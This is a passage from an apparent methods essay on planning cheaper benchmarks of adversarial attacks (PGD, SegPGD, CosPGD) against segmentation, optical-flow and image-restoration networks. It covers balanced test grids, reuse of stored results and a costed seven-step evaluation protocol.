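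A team can also leave out tests that nearly duplicate others. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that object detectors' scores under two- and three-dimensional image corruptions were strongly correlated, and suggests that future comparisons can usually skip the three-dimensional ones, which take longer to compute. It also reports very strong correlations between mIoU, class accuracy and pixel accuracy, and uses only mIoU in its analysis. Leaving out the other two metrics simplifies the results but saves almost no computation, because one attacked prediction provides all three scores.

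The same approach could work for attacks. If two attacks rank the pilot networks in nearly the same order, a benchmark of networks can drop the slower one. A comparison of attacks still needs both, since they may rank networks alike but differ greatly in strength. This agreement also may not hold for a new architecture, as happened with Mask2Former, which was merely harder to attack. Datasets are riskier to drop, because clean scores carry over between them much better than robustness does.

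Another way to save runs is to test a balanced part of the grid. Three attacks, three values of ε and three datasets give 27 combinations. The following nine include every attack once with every ε and once with every dataset:

| Attack | Small ε | Medium ε | Large ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
| SegPGD | Cityscapes | ADE20K | PASCAL VOC |
| CosPGD | ADE20K | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes |

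Each attack's average covers the same datasets and values of ε, with a third of the runs needed to test every combination. But if CosPGD does unusually well in its last run, the table can't show whether the large ε or Cityscapes is responsible. On adversarially trained networks, the ranking of CosPGD and SegPGD does depend on ε. It would be safer to test all nine combinations of attack and ε on one dataset, then repeat a single ε on the other two, for a total of 15 runs. None of the large benchmarks for dense prediction seems to have used a balanced design like the one in the table.

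### Reusing published results

If a user requests an evaluation that SemSegBench already contains, its software retrieves the stored result instead of running the attack again. This avoids all of the attack's computation, but a single mIoU for the dataset isn't enough to compute a bootstrap interval or find the worst attack for each image.

These calculations need the counts for each image, which take up little space. For PASCAL VOC, two counts for each of 21 classes on 1,449 images make about 61,000 numbers, or 0.24 MB per attack run. The attacked images, at 512 × 512 pixels and one byte per colour value, take about 1.1 GB per run, or roughly 460 GB for 400 runs. A benchmark could publish the counts for every run and the attacked images for only some of them.

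Maho and colleagues argue that the pixel values of an attacked image should be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file. Rounding to whole numbers keeps a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, because the limit is a whole number of brightness levels. But rounding also erases any change smaller than half a level, which could be most of the perturbation under an ℓ2 limit as small as SemSegBench's. Attacks under such a small limit need either a more precise file format or a score measured after rounding.

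Logs of passes, seeds, running times and peak memory take up almost no space and would also help other researchers estimate costs.

Stored perturbations can't replace a white-box attack on a new network, because they come from a different network's gradients. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) classifies such attacks as transfer attacks, a form of black-box attack. If a stored perturbation fools the new network, that failure is real, but a perturbation calculated from the new network's own gradients might still succeed where the stored one doesn't.

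*Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) ran an automated search for network designs and tested each candidate on 2,812 stored adversarial images from earlier attacks on other networks. This quick test can filter many candidates, but it is too unreliable for a final ranking. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer better between networks with the same type of training. Images made by attacking ordinary networks would therefore probably make an adversarially trained network look more robust than it is.

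A new white-box attack could also start from stored perturbations, and might then need fewer iterations. This seems to be untested on dense prediction, and a poor starting point could make the attack weaker. A team that tries this should also run the attack from a random start.

### A protocol for the three tasks

The following protocol compares untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, the only setting that the CosPGD experiments cover on all three tasks. It uses four networks per task, including adversarially trained ones where public weights exist. It runs PGD and CosPGD on every task, and SegPGD only on segmentation.

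1. **Images.** Choose 500 images from PASCAL VOC, 150 frame pairs from KITTI 2015 and 200 photographs from GoPro, spread over its different video recordings. Set aside another 50 images or pairs per task for pilot runs. This uses all 200 KITTI pairs with public ground truth.
2. **Perturbation size.** Run PGD for ten iterations on the pilot images with five values of ε, and choose two at which the networks differ clearly.
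3. **Step size.** Run every attack for 100 iterations on the pilot images with three step sizes, using the larger ε. Keep the best step size for each attack. All runs have the full length, so a slow start can't eliminate a good setting.
4. **Chance.** Repeat each attack on the pilot images with four more random seeds. The worst of the five results for each image also shows how much restarts would add.
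5. **Main runs.** Run every attack for 100 iterations at both values of ε, and score the results after 20 and 100. SegPGD needs a separate 20-iteration run.
6. **Results.** Compute bootstrap intervals for the differences between attacks, resampling whole recordings for GoPro. Call an attack stronger only if the interval excludes zero and most of the seeds agree.
7. **Publication.** Release the scores for each image, the logs and a sample of the attacked images.

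The table gives the total number of gradient evaluations for all four networks. The times per evaluation for segmentation and flow come from Agnihotri and colleagues' measurements of UNet and RAFT. The time for restoration is an assumption.

| Task | Pilot runs, including seeds | Main runs | Seconds per evaluation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 430,000 | 1,280,000 | 0.15 | 71 |
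| Optical flow | 290,000 | 240,000 | 0.26 | 38 |
| Restoration | 290,000 | 320,000 | 1 (assumed) | 169 |

The total is about 280 GPU-hours, or 12 days on one GPU and a day and a half on eight, not counting the time to load images and save results. Segmentation alone would take about 1,300 GPU-hours with all 1,449 images, both norms, three values of ε and three seeds. Larger networks would take longer in either case.

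The protocol leaves out ℓ2 attacks, such as PCFA. It also leaves out targeted attacks, where CosPGD had its clearest advantage on optical flow. Adding main runs with zero motion as the target would take about 17 more hours. With only 150 frame pairs, small differences between flow attacks will probably remain uncertain.

Most of the evidence for these savings comes from image classification, so a team should check the protocol on at least one network per task. For segmentation, attacking one network on the remaining PASCAL VOC images would add about 25 hours. If the attacks rank differently on the full dataset than on the 500-image subset, the subset is too small.

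The restoration estimate is the least certain. Running PGD on ten GoPro photographs for 5 iterations and then for 25 would show the time per iteration and the overhead, and should take only a few minutes. If a gradient evaluation takes three seconds instead of one, the restoration runs would take more than 500 GPU-hours, and the team would have to use fewer photographs or fewer networks.
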